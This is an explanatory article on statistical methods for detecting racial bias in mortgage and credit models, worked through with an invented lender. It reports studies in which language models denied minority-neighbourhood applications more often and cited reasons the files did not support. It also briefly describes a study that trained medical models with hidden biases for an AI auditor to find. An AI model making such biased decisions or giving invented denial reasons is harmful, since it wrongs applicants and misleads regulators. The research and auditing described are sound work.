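McNemar's test can miss direct use of race because it only compares the number of changes in each direction. Joshi trained four kinds of models, with race as an input, to predict which people released from US prisons would reoffend, and then swapped each person's recorded race. The random forest's prediction changed for 681 of about 25,750 people. Among White people, 136 predictions became more favorable and 153 less favorable (χ² = 1). The changes for Black people were also fairly balanced, at 208 and 184. Neither difference is statistically significant.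 A mortgage model that did this would treat hundreds of applicants differently because of race, even if the favorable and unfavorable changes within each group roughly canceled out.

The raw number of changes has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't show whom the model favors. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) makes this point about its own flip rate, the share of decisions that change when researchers swap the country attached to an account. An auditor should therefore report b and c separately. If a model always gives the same answer for the same input, a single decision that changes after a race swap proves that race affected that applicant's result. McNemar's test instead checks whether the changes run against one group.

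Whether a decision changes also depends on how close the applicant is to the cutoff. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, first tried to flag biased decisions by the share of each score's explanation that came from protected attributes and their proxies. On US census data, this method did worse than chance (AUC 0.265). A large share may make no difference to the result for a rejected applicant far below the cutoff, while a small contribution can be decisive for someone near it.

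Barach's replacement sets the suspect inputs to the values of the better-treated group, scores each person again and measures how much the score changes. With location as the suspect input for the invented lender, it would treat every property as if it were outside Z, reverse the 170 denials and account for 13 of the 17.5 points in the gap. The method needs only two submissions per applicant, but it misses any proxy that the auditor leaves off the list of suspect inputs. In Barach's tests, correcting all the flagged decisions still did not bring the groups to parity, because inputs classed as merit carried information about the protected attributes.

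### Pairs that could exist

Like interventional TreeSHAP, a swap can create an unrealistic applicant. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) object to swapping race while holding the ZIP code fixed, since segregation makes some combinations rare or absent. A location swap has the same problem if, for example, the auditor moves a $900,000 house into a tract where no home sells for more than $300,000.

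Popoola and Sheppard instead pair each person with a real person from the other group who had the same actual outcome and the most similar financial characteristics. This keeps every file realistic but loses the main strength of a swap, that only one thing differs. Joshi found that the two approaches can give opposite results. With gradient-boosted trees, changing a White person's record to Black usually made the prediction more favorable, but the same model treated Black people more harshly than their nearest neighbors of the other race. A likely reason is that the neighbors also differed in recorded details that vary with race. Swaps are better evidence of how a lender's model uses an input, while matching is better evidence of how similar people fare in practice.

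A swap that leaves the decision unchanged may still change the reasons for it. Popoola and Sheppard compared how neural networks weighed each input for the two people in a matched pair, including pairs from 2024 HMDA data. Several methods that equalized outcomes left large differences in how the inputs were weighed. On a German credit dataset, with gender as the protected attribute, three of these methods gave about 90 percent of people the same decision as their match but for different reasons. That figure probably overstates the bias, because matched people are not identical and even a fair model would weigh their inputs somewhat differently. The technique relies on gradients, which are zero almost everywhere in a tree model, so an auditor of trees would compare Shapley values instead.

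### A neighborhood swap on real mortgage applications

In the November 2026 study *Hidden in the Reasons*, University of Washington researchers used swaps to test both the decisions and the reasons of four open language models. The design also works for tree models and any other system that accepts an application and returns a decision.

The study started with 2023 HMDA records of conventional home-purchase applications that real lenders had denied in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. Each application came from a census tract that was at least half Black, at least half Hispanic or at least 30 percent Asian. The study matched each of these tracts with one in the same metropolitan area that was at least 70 percent White and less than 20 percent Hispanic, and whose relative income was within 10 percent of the original tract's. It then replaced the original tract's relative income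 and minority population share with the matched tract's values, and left the applicant's income, loan amount, DTI and LTV unchanged. This produced 8,373 pairs of applications. Four models evaluated both versions of each application under four sets of instructions, for a total of 267,936 evaluations. The models never saw the applicant's race.

Three of the four models denied the minority-tract version significantly more often. The researchers ran McNemar's test for each of 15 combinations of state and group and corrected for the number of tests. Llama-3.1-8B had a significant gap in all 15. Its largest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic tracts in New York, where it denied about 55 percent of the original versions and 34 percent of the White-tract versions. A Llama model adapted for finance had significant gaps in 13 combinations, Qwen2.5-7B in 11, and Mistral-7B in only two, both under 2.5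 points.

Mistral would pass most audits that looked only at decisions. But when it denied both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the minority-tract version. In New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for Hispanic-tract versions and 2.56 for White-tract versions. It also chose the vague code "Other", which gives applicants little to act on, for 51.3 percent of the minority-tract versions there and 7.7 percent of the White-tract versions.

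The remaining models gave reasons that the applications did not support. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral more often for minority tracts in 13 of the 15 combinations, although the LTV was the same in both versions. The finance model cited credit history more often in seven, although the applications contained no credit information. The models' codes matched the real lenders' codes slightly less well for the minority-tract versions, so these extra reasons did not come from the lenders.

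The researchers also added instructions against bias. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore neighborhood demographics cut its average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, but a general instruction to be fair and obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8. With the general instruction, the number of combinations across the four models in which "Other" appeared significantly more often for minority tracts rose from 20 to 35 out of 60.

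These gaps are probably larger than a lender would see in practice. The prompts omitted credit scores and savings, which may have made the models rely more on the neighborhood, and they stated each tract's minority percentage, which few lenders would give a model. Lenders had denied every application in the sample, so it excludes strong ones that any model would approve in either tract. The models were also small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and no underwriter reviewed the results. The researchers also summarize earlier studies that put race itself into the prompt. Bowen and co-authors, for instance, built 6,000 applications from 1,000 HMDA records and found racial disparities in the decisions of GPT-4 Turbo, which newer OpenAI models have long since replaced.

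To run the same audit on a tree ensemble, an auditor would submit both versions to the lender's model, count b and c, and compute the Shapley values for every pair that the model denied twice. The last step is useful because location can contribute to a denial without changing the decision. The invented tree, for example, denies a low scorer with a DTI of 50 both inside and outside Z. With all low scorers as the comparison group, location contributes +0.079 to the denial in Z and −0.121 to the denial elsewhere, so an applicant in Z might receive a letter that lists the property's location among the reasons.

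### Planting bias in two million applications

Swap tests examine a finished model. Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, planted bias to study how it gets into a model. Tenev works at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, but wrote in a personal capacity. The data were 2,067,993 applications for conventional 30-year home-purchase loans from the 2018 HMDA file. Lenders had denied 9.5 percent of Hispanic or Latino applicants and 6.2 percent of all other applicants.

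Tenev relabeled randomly chosen approved Hispanic applicants as denied until the group's denial rate had doubled to about 19 percent, which took roughly 14,000 changes. Other applicants' records stayed the same. The false denials had nothing to do with credit, so a good model should not repeat them. Tenev trained XGBoost on 80 percent of the altered file and tested it on the rest. The inputs excluded ethnicity and consisted of credit score, combined LTV, DTI, income, property value, construction method, property type, number of units, state and county. The cutoff matched the altered file's overall denial rate of 7.2 percent.

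The model denied 17.3 percent of Hispanic applicants and 6.4 percent of the others, so leaving out ethnicity removed little of the planted bias. The trees could combine county, income, property type and the other inputs to identify the kinds of applications that were labeled as denied unusually often in the altered data.

Tenev tried three repairs that use ethnicity during development but not as an input to the final decision rule. Two applicants with the same file therefore get the same prediction whatever their ethnicity.

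- **Penalized training.** A variant of XGBoost called FairXGBoost penalizes any association between its predictions and ethnicity, as well as prediction errors. The developer chooses the size of the penalty, and Tenev describes the value used, 0.2, as somewhat arbitrary.
- **Averaging over groups.** The developer trains a model with ethnicity as an input, scores each applicant as Hispanic and as non-Hispanic, and averages the two predictions by each group's share of the population. Suppose a file has a 25 percent chance of denial if Hispanic and 8 percent if not. Hispanic applicants make up 7.2 percent of the sample, so everyone with that file gets 9.2 percent.
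- **Most favorable group.** The developer uses the same two predictions and keeps the better one, 8 percent in this example. This method is Tenev's own.

The table gives each model's denial rates and its accuracy, measured as the AUC for distinguishing applications that lenders actually denied from those they approved.

| | Hispanic denial rate | Other applicants' denial rate | AUC against the original decisions |
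|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% | |
| Training data with planted bias | 19.3% | 6.2% | |
| XGBoost without ethnicity | 17.3% | 6.4% | 0.784 |
| Penalized training | 10.9% | 6.9% | 0.704 |
| Average over groups | 13.5% | 6.7% | 0.785 |
| Most favorable group | 13.6% | 6.7% | 0.785 |

Penalized training comes closest to the original rate for Hispanic applicants, but it does so by making the model less accurate. Of all the versions, the penalized model identified the fewest applications that lenders had actually denied and refused the most non-Hispanic applicants whom lenders had approved. As predictions get less accurate, every group's denial rate moves toward the average, so a small gap alone is weak evidence that a repair worked.

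The averaging and most-favorable methods left a larger gap and kept their accuracy. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the cutoff, because Tenev held the overall denial rate at the inflated 7.2 percent, so every model denied more applicants than the lenders originally had. The biased model's AUC, 0.784, is almost the same as the AUCs of these two methods. Tenev gives no confidence intervals, and a difference of 0.001 is negligible, so a developer who compared these models only on AUC would have no reason to choose a repaired one.

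Scoring each file under both ethnicities is a swap test on a model of the lenders' past decisions. After Tenev planted the bias, 97 percent of Hispanic applicants did better when the model scored them as non-Hispanic, compared with 82 percent under the original decisions. The 82 percent figure shows that the relationship between a file and its outcome differed between the groups. At a DTI above 80, for instance, lenders denied 75 percent of Hispanic applicants and 80 percent of the others. The figure doesn't prove that lenders discriminated in 2018, because HMDA records omit some of what underwriters consider, and it doesn't measure how much better those applicants did.

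### Planting bias by neighborhood

In a second test, Tenev planted the bias by location, changing approvals to denials until the total matched the first test, starting with the census tracts that had the highest Hispanic share. This also affected some non-Hispanic applicants in those tracts. XGBoost again reproduced the bias without ethnicity as an input, even though its finest location input was the county, which is much larger than a tract.

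The most-favorable-group method did badly here, leaving about two thirds of the false denials of Hispanic applicants in place and repeating nearly half of those of other applicants. It gives everyone the treatment of the better-treated group, but in these tracts both groups had been denied. It would also fail on the invented lender, because White and Black applicants in Z face the same limit.

Averaging worked much better once Tenev averaged over county as well as ethnicity. However, the model then loses any legitimate information in county, and the developer has to know that the bias entered through location. Taking the most favorable result over every county is not realistic, because nearly every applicant would be approved in at least one.

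The effect of averaging also depends heavily on the cutoff. Suppose the invented lender averaged its tree's decisions over the locations of its 700 low scorers. Because 425 of them are in Z, every low scorer with a DTI of 40 would get a denial score of 0.607. If the lender denied anyone with a denial score above 0.5, it would refuse all 280 applicants in that debt range. The address would no longer matter, but the denial gap would fall only from 17.5 points to 16.5. With a cutoff of 0.65, the lender would approve all 280, and the gap would be 4.5 points.

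### Why a fully explained denial can still be biased

Tenev's model without ethnicity would pass a common test for gaps between Hispanic and other applicants with identical inputs. Its predictions depend only on credit score, debt, location and similar inputs, so two applicants who match on all of them always get the same result. Tenev warns against concluding from this that either the model or the decisions behind it were unbiased. The bias is certain in this case because Tenev planted it.

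Any model that excludes race must give this result, whatever data trained it. Matching applicants on every input a model uses removes every difference the model can produce, including differences caused by a proxy for race. Among the invented lender's low scorers with a DTI above 36 and up to 45, the tree denies 150 of 200 Black applicants (75 percent) and 20 of 80 White applicants (25 percent). If the auditor compares only applicants seeking property in the same area, the gap is zero. Both calculations are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether location is a legitimate reason to deny a loan.

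### How often audits catch a planted bias

Researchers know the size of a bias they plant, so they can also use it to measure how well an audit works. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, simulated 5,000 loan applicants, 1,712 of them women, and deliberately lowered the women's salaries and bank balances. The simulated bank considered only salary and balance, so swapping gender alone would have changed none of its decisions, yet it approved 13.5 percent of women and 40 percent of men.

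One audit compared each woman's 15 most similar women with her 15 most similar men and flagged 55 women, or 3.2 percent. A second audit of the same women changed each woman's gender and raised her salary and balance to what the simulation implied for a man, then looked for men similar to this adjusted profile. For example, it raised one woman's salary from 35,000 to 50,796 and her balance from 7,048 to 13,852. This audit flagged 288 women, or 16.8 percent.

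The second audit found 233 cases that the first did not, because it counts a pay gap that arose before anyone applied against the bank. Whether a lender should answer for that gap is a legal and ethical question, so the first audit did not necessarily miss those cases. The second audit also needs a causal model of how gender affects pay. Alvarez and Ruggieri knew theirs because they had written the simulation, and they accept that real disputes have no such ground truth. For judging a lender's own conduct, the first audit's narrower comparison seems fairer.

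Other recent work builds test beds for auditors. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) simulates a loan application process in which researchers can set how much bias enters the data. *Access Denied* (2025) simulates audits of XGBoost models with different levels of access to data and compares each conclusion with that of a baseline audit. It counts reports of nonexistent disparities as errors, which is useful because an audit that flagged every lender would catch every planted bias.

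The most demanding design comes from medicine. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers trained medical language models with hidden biases, one of them racial, and set an AI agent to find them. The agent wrote its own test cases, then judged the model biased or clean, or the result inconclusive, and described any bias it found in its own words. To keep the agent from finding the bias by a shortcut, the researchers also mentioned patients' ethnicity at random in ordinary questions and balanced right and wrong answers across the biased and unbiased sets.

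Comparable catch rates for audits of mortgage tree models are hard to find, but some can be calculated. Swapping a random applicant's location changes the invented lender's decision 14 percent of the time, so 20 random pairs would have about a 95 percent chance of revealing the rule. A rule that affected one applicant in 200 would take about 600 pairs to reveal with the same probability. An auditor who has the trees can also use the verification software of Zhao and colleagues, which keeps upper and lower bounds on the share of possible applicants affected, so even an unfinished run gives a usable range.

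## Comparing denial rates among similar applicants: the method

An auditor who has only a file of past decisions can compare applicants who looked alike on paper, but cannot submit test applications or look inside the trees. If the lender denied Black applicants more often than White applicants with the same credit score and debt, something other than score and debt made the difference. The calculation is easy, but it is hard to decide what "alike" should mean and to notice who is missing from the file.

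The basic quantity is the conditional denial probability, the chance of denial for applicants of a given race who share stated characteristics:

P(denied | race = r, X = x).

X might be a credit score band combined with a DTI band, and the auditor estimates the probability by dividing denials by applications among the people of race r in that band. Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, define the corresponding gap as the difference between two groups' probabilities at the same x. This gives a separate gap for every combination of characteristics. To get one number, the residual gap, the auditor has to average them:

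residual gap = Σ wₓ [P(denied | Black, x) − P(denied | White, x)],

where the weights wₓ add up to 1. The formula does not dictate the weights, and they matter a great deal.

### The invented lender, band by band

Suppose the auditor sorts the invented lender's 2,000 applicants into five bands of score and DTI, without looking at location.

| Credit score | DTI (percent) | Black applicants | Black denial rate | White applicants | White denial rate | Gap (points) |
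|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 680 or more | Up to 50 | 475 | 0% | 760 | 0% | 0 |
| 680 or more | Above 50 | 25 | 100% | 40 | 100% | 0 |
| Below 680 | Up to 36 | 200 | 0% | 80 | 0% | 0 |
| Below 680 | Above 36, up to 45 | 200 | 75% | 80 | 25% | 50 |
| Below 680 | Above 45 | 100 | 100% | 40 | 100% | 0 |

Only one band has a gap in denial rates, and it is 50 points. That band holds 20 percent of the Black applicants and 8 percent of the White ones. If each band is weighted by the percentage of all Black applicants in it, the average gap is 0.20 × 50 = 10 points. If the weights are the percentages of White applicants instead, it is 0.08 × 50 = 4 points. The raw gap was 17.5 points.

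The first average, 10 points, means that the lender would have denied 100 fewer Black applicants if it had denied them at the rate for White applicants in the same band. The second, 4 points, means that it would have denied 40 more White applicants if it had denied them at the rate for Black applicants in the same band. An audit concerned with harm to Black applicants should normally use the first. A lender could use the second to attribute 13.5 of the 17.5 points, or 77 percent of the raw gap, to credit scores, while a plaintiff using the first would attribute only 43 percent to them. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, so an audit report should state its weights.

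Even the larger figure undercounts the people the location rule harmed. The lender denied 150 Black applicants because of their addresses, but the residual gap includes only 100 excess denials because it measures the difference between groups, and the rule also led the lender to deny a quarter of the White applicants in that band.

### Leaving out too much, or controlling for too much

Controlling for credit score and DTI reduces the gap from 17.5 points to 10. An auditor who omitted credit score would have attributed the other 7.5 points to race, although they arise because more Black applicants have low scores. This is omitted-variable bias, which occurs when a factor that affects the decision also differs by race and is missing from the comparison. *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending* (Chernin, Oka and Oswald, 2025) gives the example of a lender that denies anyone with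 a recent bankruptcy. If bankruptcies are more common among minority applicants and the data do not record them, the comparison will show a racial gap even though the lender ignored race.

Adding controls to capture every relevant factor can create the opposite error, included-variable bias, which occurs when a comparison controls for something that should not excuse the difference. If the auditor also sorts the invented lender's applicants by location, the residual gap is zero in every band under any weights. Similarly, the model that Tenev trained on biased data would pass a comparison of applicants with identical inputs.

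Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues show the same thing in *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, using *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 Supreme Court case about an employer that required a high-school diploma for promotion. In their simplified version, an employee's chance of promotion is E × H, where E is experience, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and H is 1 for employees with a diploma and 0 for the rest. Race plays no part in the decision, but it has a correlation of ρ with holding a diploma. The racial gap in promotion is zero among employees with the same experience and diploma status, but averages ρ/2 when employees are matched on experience alone. If 30 percent of Black employees and 70 percent of White employees have diplomas, ρ is −0.4, and the company promotes Black employees 20 percentage points less often. The Court held that the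 diploma requirement had little to do with job performance, so matching on experience alone captures the harm it was concerned with.

The right controls therefore depend on whether the test is for disparate treatment or disparate impact. Elzayn and colleagues cite the law professor Ian Ayres's rule of thumb that a treatment test should control for anything that plausibly influenced the decision, while an impact test should control only for factors with a plausible business justification. Jung and colleagues add that even a treatment test should leave out clear proxies for race. For the invented lender, a treatment test that controls for location gives a gap of zero, which is correct if the lender adopted the rule without regard to race. If the lender chose area Z as a stand-in for race, location is a clear proxy and the test should leave it out. An impact test leaves location out unless the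 lender can justify using it, and without location the gap is 10 points.

Location is a particularly difficult control in real mortgage data. Elzayn and colleagues note that refusing loans because of the neighborhood is generally illegal redlining, but that a bank may under some conditions consider the state of nearby properties or how its loans are spread among neighborhoods. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, left geography out of their comparisons for another reason. Some lenders adjust interest rates by area and others do not, and the data do not show which. Because race, place and lender are related, controlling for place would absorb some differences that have more to do with race.

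### Using risk to choose the controls

Most inputs carry at least some information about repayment, so few are as clearly irrelevant as the diploma requirement in *Griggs*. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) proposed risk-adjusted regression as a way to avoid judging each input separately. The analyst first estimates each applicant's risk from all the available data, then compares decisions between racial groups after adjusting only for that estimate, and finally tests how much the result would change if the estimates were wrong. An input therefore affects the comparison only to the extent that it predicts risk. The paper applied the method to data on 2.2 million police stops in New York City and found that traditional tests could substantially understate disparities.

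If low scorers with a DTI of 40 were equally likely to default in area Z and elsewhere, the invented lender's applicants in that band would all have the same estimated risk, and the 50-point gap would remain. If defaults were more common in Z, the estimates there would rise and part of the gap would correctly disappear.

We can't tell which is true from the lender's own records, because it has never lent to a low scorer in Z with a DTI above 36 and so has no repayment history for the applicants in dispute. The third step therefore matters most here. In Jung and colleagues' method, the analyst assumes that true and estimated risks differ by at most some amount on average, then finds the largest and smallest disparities consistent with that assumption and the known outcomes. A gap that remains only when the risk estimates are assumed to be almost perfect is weak evidence of discrimination.

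### Stratified tables and matching

Sorting applicants into bands, as in the table above, is called stratification. It assumes that people within a band are alike in every way that matters, but it doesn't require a model of how denial depends on score or debt. However, the number of cells multiplies with each added variable. Ten score bands, ten DTI bands and ten LTV bands make 1,000 cells, and many will have no Black or no White applicants to compare. Adding the census tract leaves many more cells without a comparison, and in a segregated city these may be concentrated in the neighborhoods where discrimination is suspected.

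The Mantel-Haenszel test checks whether the gaps across all the bands could be chance. For each band k, let aₖ be the number of Black applicants denied and Eₖ the number expected if denials were unrelated to race, which is the band's denials multiplied by the Black share of its applicants. The statistic is

χ² = [Σ (aₖ − Eₖ)]² / Σ Vₖ,

where Vₖ, the variance, is (Black × White × denied × approved) / [n²(n − 1)] for a band of n applicants. Four of the invented lender's bands contribute nothing, because the lender made the same decision for everyone in them. In the fifth, it denied 170 of 280 applicants. The expected number of Black denials is 170 × 200/280, or 121.4, and the actual number is 150. With a variance of 13.7, χ² is 59.7, far above the same cutoff of 3.84 that applies to McNemar's test.

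The same method gives a combined odds ratio. The odds of denial in that band are 3 to 1 for Black applicants and 1 to 3 for White applicants, an odds ratio of 9. The combined ratio is most useful when the odds ratio is similar in every band. Because the test adds up the deviations before squaring them, a band where the lender favors Black applicants can cancel one where it favors White applicants.

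Matching pairs each Black applicant with a White applicant who has a similar file and compares the two decisions. Like stratification, it assumes that the recorded characteristics capture everything relevant. Its result also depends on how the auditor handles scarce matches. The invented lender's fourth band has 200 Black applicants and only 80 White ones. If each White applicant can be matched several times, the gap is 10 points, the same as the Black-weighted average. If each can be matched only once, 300 of the 1,000 Black applicants in the file go unmatched, 120 of them in that band, and the gap among the remaining 700 pairs is 5.7 points. Auditors should report how many applicants they dropped in matching and who those applicants were.

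### Regression with a race term

Regression allows many more controls, because it borrows information across cells instead of requiring both races in each. The usual form is

denial = β × Black + h(X) + error,

where h is some function of the controls and β is the residual gap. In a simple linear version, h gives each control a fixed weight, which assumes that each extra point of DTI raises the chance of denial by the same amount. Lenders do not behave this way. In the data of Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, denials jump when DTI passes 50 percent. Replacing straight lines with bands of 10 points for credit score and 5 points for DTI and LTV lowered their estimated Black-White gap for standard purchase loans from 4.8 points to 3.2. Part of what the linear version attributed to race was therefore a badly fitted debt limit.

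Even with perfectly chosen bands, the auditor does not choose how the regression weights them. With one indicator per band, an ordinary linear regression weights each band by (Black × White)/n, which favors large bands with similar numbers of Black and White applicants. The invented lender's fourth band gets 12.7 percent of the total weight, and β is 6.3 points.

Estimating a single β also means assuming that race has the same effect on every applicant. At the invented lender, the gap was 50 points in one band and zero in the others, so no applicant faced a gap of 6.3 points. A tree easily produces this pattern, because the split on location applies only to low scorers and matters only for some levels of debt. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. If another rule led the lender to deny White applicants in the first band 9.8 points more often than Black applicants, β would be almost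 zero and the lender would appear to have no racial gap.

To detect a rule that falls hardest on one segment, the auditor has to let the race effect vary, by adding products of race and the other inputs or by fitting a more flexible model. Letting the controls interact only with each other is not enough. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev included every combination of their score, DTI and LTV bands in one version, and the estimate stayed at 3.2 points. That version allows a debt limit to vary with credit score, but it still estimates one race effect for all Black applicants.

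### Switching race on and off in a fitted model

A tree ensemble can find such interactions without being told where to look. The auditor trains one to predict the lender's past decisions, with race as an input. For each applicant i the auditor then asks the model for two predictions, one with race set to Black and one with race set to White, and records the difference:

bᵢ = g(xᵢ, Black) − g(xᵢ, White).

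Elzayn and colleagues used this method with gradient-boosted trees on HMDA data, using credit score, DTI, LTV, income, loan amount, loan term, loan purpose, state and whether there was a co-applicant. They averaged the differences over the whole population. For the invented lender, an ideal model that excludes location would find a difference of 50 points for the 280 people in the fourth band and zero for the other 1,720. The average is 7 points, but the individual differences are more useful because they also show which applicants face the gap.

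This method resembles the swap test, but it queries the auditor's imitation of the lender, which can be wrong in ways that the lender's own model cannot. When race and another input carry overlapping information, the trees may split on the other input, so switching race changes little. A program that limits tree size may also never split on race within a small group. The auditor should check the model's predictions on applications it has not seen. The auditor can also add a known bias to the data, as in the planting experiments, and see whether the method recovers it.

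The method produced the smallest gap of any that Elzayn and colleagues tried, possibly because flexible trees account better for legitimate lending rules, or because some of the influence of race was attributed to inputs such as state and loan amount. Across all the controls and models they used, the largest estimate was more than six times the smallest.

For the invented lender, the different methods give the following range of results from the same data and with the same controls for score and DTI.

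| Method | Estimated gap (points) |
|---|---|
| No controls | 17.5 |
| Bands, weighted by Black applicants | 10 |
| Matching, each White applicant used as often as needed | 10 |
| Tree ensemble with race switched, averaged over everyone | 7 |
| Regression with one race term | 6.3 |
| Matching, each White applicant used once | 5.7 |
| Bands, weighted by White applicants | 4 |
| Bands, with location as an extra control | 0 |

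### A test built for credit scoring models

Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, offer a general test for lenders and regulators, which works with any kind of model because it needs only the decisions. The paper by Hurlin and colleagues appeared in the journal *Management Science* in January 2026. Their version for similar applicants starts by dividing people into risk classes, either by choosing the important characteristics or by letting a clustering program form the groups. In each class the auditor fills in a table with four cells (each race, approved and denied) and works out the counts to expect if race and decision were unrelated. The statistic is

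F = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected,

summed over all cells of all classes. If the model is fair in this sense, F follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are classes.

For the invented lender's fourth band, F is 59.9, close to the Mantel-Haenszel result. The auditor has to leave out the other bands because each has an outcome with no applicants, and the F test assumes that every cell has a positive probability. With several usable bands, the two tests can disagree. F squares each band's deviation before adding, so gaps in opposite directions accumulate instead of canceling. F can therefore detect a tree with offsetting rules that the Mantel-Haenszel test would miss, but it does not show which group the lender favors.

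Hurlin and colleagues tried the test on 1,000 German consumer loans, 310 of them to women, with gender as the protected attribute. Most models trained without gender passed, including a single decision tree. They then retrained the tree, again using ordinary industry procedures, and changed only the range of settings that the training program searched, allowing less depth and larger minimum group sizes. The second tree failed nearly every fairness test and classified 79.0 percent of loans correctly, compared with 81.5 percent for the first.

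One input behind the failure was whether the applicant had a telephone, which was only weakly related to gender or default. When the researchers gave every applicant the same value for this input, the p-value of the test for equal approval rates rose from 0.02 to 0.52, while the AUC fell only from 0.839 to 0.833.

These results show the risk of reading too much into one pass or failure. The sample included only 310 women, so a moderate gap may not reach significance. The conditional test used only two risk classes, and the researchers trained and tested the models on the same loans. Because the results are sensitive to the model's settings, a lender could also retrain a tree until it passed, so an auditor should ask for the results of the discarded versions.

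### Applicants the records miss

All these methods compare only applicants whose decision and race are on file. Suppose 100 of the 150 Black applicants whom the invented lender denied because of their address dropped out of the comparison. Although the lender's rule would be the same, the Black denial rate would fall from 27.5 percent to 19.4 percent, the raw gap from 17.5 points to 9.4, and the Black-weighted residual gap from 10 points to 2.8.

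Applicants could drop out of the comparison by leaving the race question blank. In the 2018 and 2019 HMDA data that Lewis-Faupel and Tenev analyzed, 11.9 percent of applications listed no race or ethnicity. Their denial rate was 4.9 percentage points higher than that of non-Hispanic White applicants, so these applications are not a random sample, and dropping them can distort the result. Auditors can keep them as a separate group, or recalculate the gap under the most and least favorable assumptions about the applicants' race and ethnicity.

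Auditors who use recorded race also need a rule for joint applications. Elzayn and colleagues use the first race and ethnicity that the main applicant reported, while Lewis-Faupel and Tenev put an application in a racial group only if no applicant on it reported another race. A Black applicant with a White co-applicant therefore counts as Black in the first study but falls into a "multiple responses" group in the second.

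Some applicants withdraw, and lenders close other files because the paperwork is incomplete. HMDA data list these outcomes separately from denials, and researchers usually discard them, as Elzayn and colleagues did. But a loan officer who tells one group that approval looks unlikely, or keeps asking it for more documents, can turn denials into withdrawals. Auditors can check for this by comparing rates of withdrawal and incompleteness by race, using the same controls as for denials, and then repeating the main analysis with these files counted as unsuccessful.

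People who never apply do not appear in lending records. Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge evidence that lenders may discourage minority borrowers from applying and give them less help if they do. In an experiment by Hanson and co-authors (2016), which Lewis-Faupel and Tenev describe, mortgage lenders were less likely to answer a request for information from someone whose name suggested they were Black. Auditors cannot detect this from lending records, so they need other methods, such as sending inquiries that differ only in the name or comparing a lender's applicants with the population it serves.

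Control variables can also hide unequal help from loan officers. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev report that applications bunch just below a DTI of 50 and an LTV of 80, which suggests that people adjust their requests to fit the limits. If a loan officer shows White applicants how to get under a limit but leaves Black applicants above it, the final files will show a real difference in debt. Controlling for DTI would then remove the effect of the officer's conduct from the measured gap in denial rates.

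### Guessing race from name and address

When race is missing, auditors often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). This combines the racial makeup of people with a given surname with the racial makeup of the area where the applicant lives. For race r, surname s and area g,

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′),

where the sum covers all racial groups. Imagine that 40 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 percent White, and that a Black person is three times as likely as a White person to live in the applicant's area. The probability that the applicant is Black is (0.4 × 3)/(0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 67 percent. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race.

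The auditor can then give each person the most likely label or count them partly in each group, here as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a White one. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, studied a personal-loan platform that could not legally collect race. They used the probabilities as weights and found broadly similar results when they used single labels instead. Similar results do not show that either method is accurate, since both start from the same probabilities.

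Errors in guessed race can shrink or inflate the measured gap. If the auditor mislabels a random 20 percent of each group at the invented lender, the measured gap falls from 17.5 points to 10.5, because each labeled group is now a mixture. Errors linked to the address can inflate the gap. Suppose the auditor knows only where each of the 700 low scorers wants to buy, and labels everyone buying in Z as Black and everyone else as White. The lender denied 60 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, so the auditor would measure a 40-point gap, while the true racial gap among low scorers is 20 points. BISG is less crude because it also uses surnames and usually relies on the applicant's current home, but it can err in the same direction when a lender's rule depends on location. For mortgages, reported race is the better measure wherever it exists, and an auditor can test BISG on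 applicants who reported their race before using it to estimate race for the rest.

### Can HMDA data prove discrimination?

Chernin and colleagues argue that HMDA data alone cannot show whether race drives loan denials. They work for Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that provides expert analysis for litigation, and they advise lawyers to consider the limits of relying on statistics alone. They picked ten lenders at random from the 168 with at least 10,000 records in 2024 and fitted three models to each lender's decisions in the public data. The first used race alone, the second added DTI, and the third added LTV, income and other characteristics. The R-squared, the share of the variation in decisions that a model accounts for, never exceeded 56 percent. The effect of the controls also varied widely across lenders, partly because the lenders had different applicants.

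Chernin and colleagues doubt that even the confidential data, which includes credit scores, is sufficient. It does not record past bankruptcies or whether the applicant answered requests for information. They point out that Bhutta and colleagues' study, which used the confidential data, had an R-squared of 39.8 percent. They recommend the approach of federal examiners, who treat regression as a first step and then read a sample of loan files.

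Missing factors can bias the estimated racial gap, as the warning says, but R-squared is a poor measure of that risk. A missing factor that affects denials biases the gap only if it also differs by race after accounting for the other controls. If a lender decided every application by lottery, R-squared would be near zero, but there would be no systematic gap. For the invented lender, score and DTI bands account for 78 percent of the variation in decisions. Adding location raises this to 100 percent but removes the gap, so choosing the analysis with the highest R-squared would mean choosing the one that hides the rule about Z.

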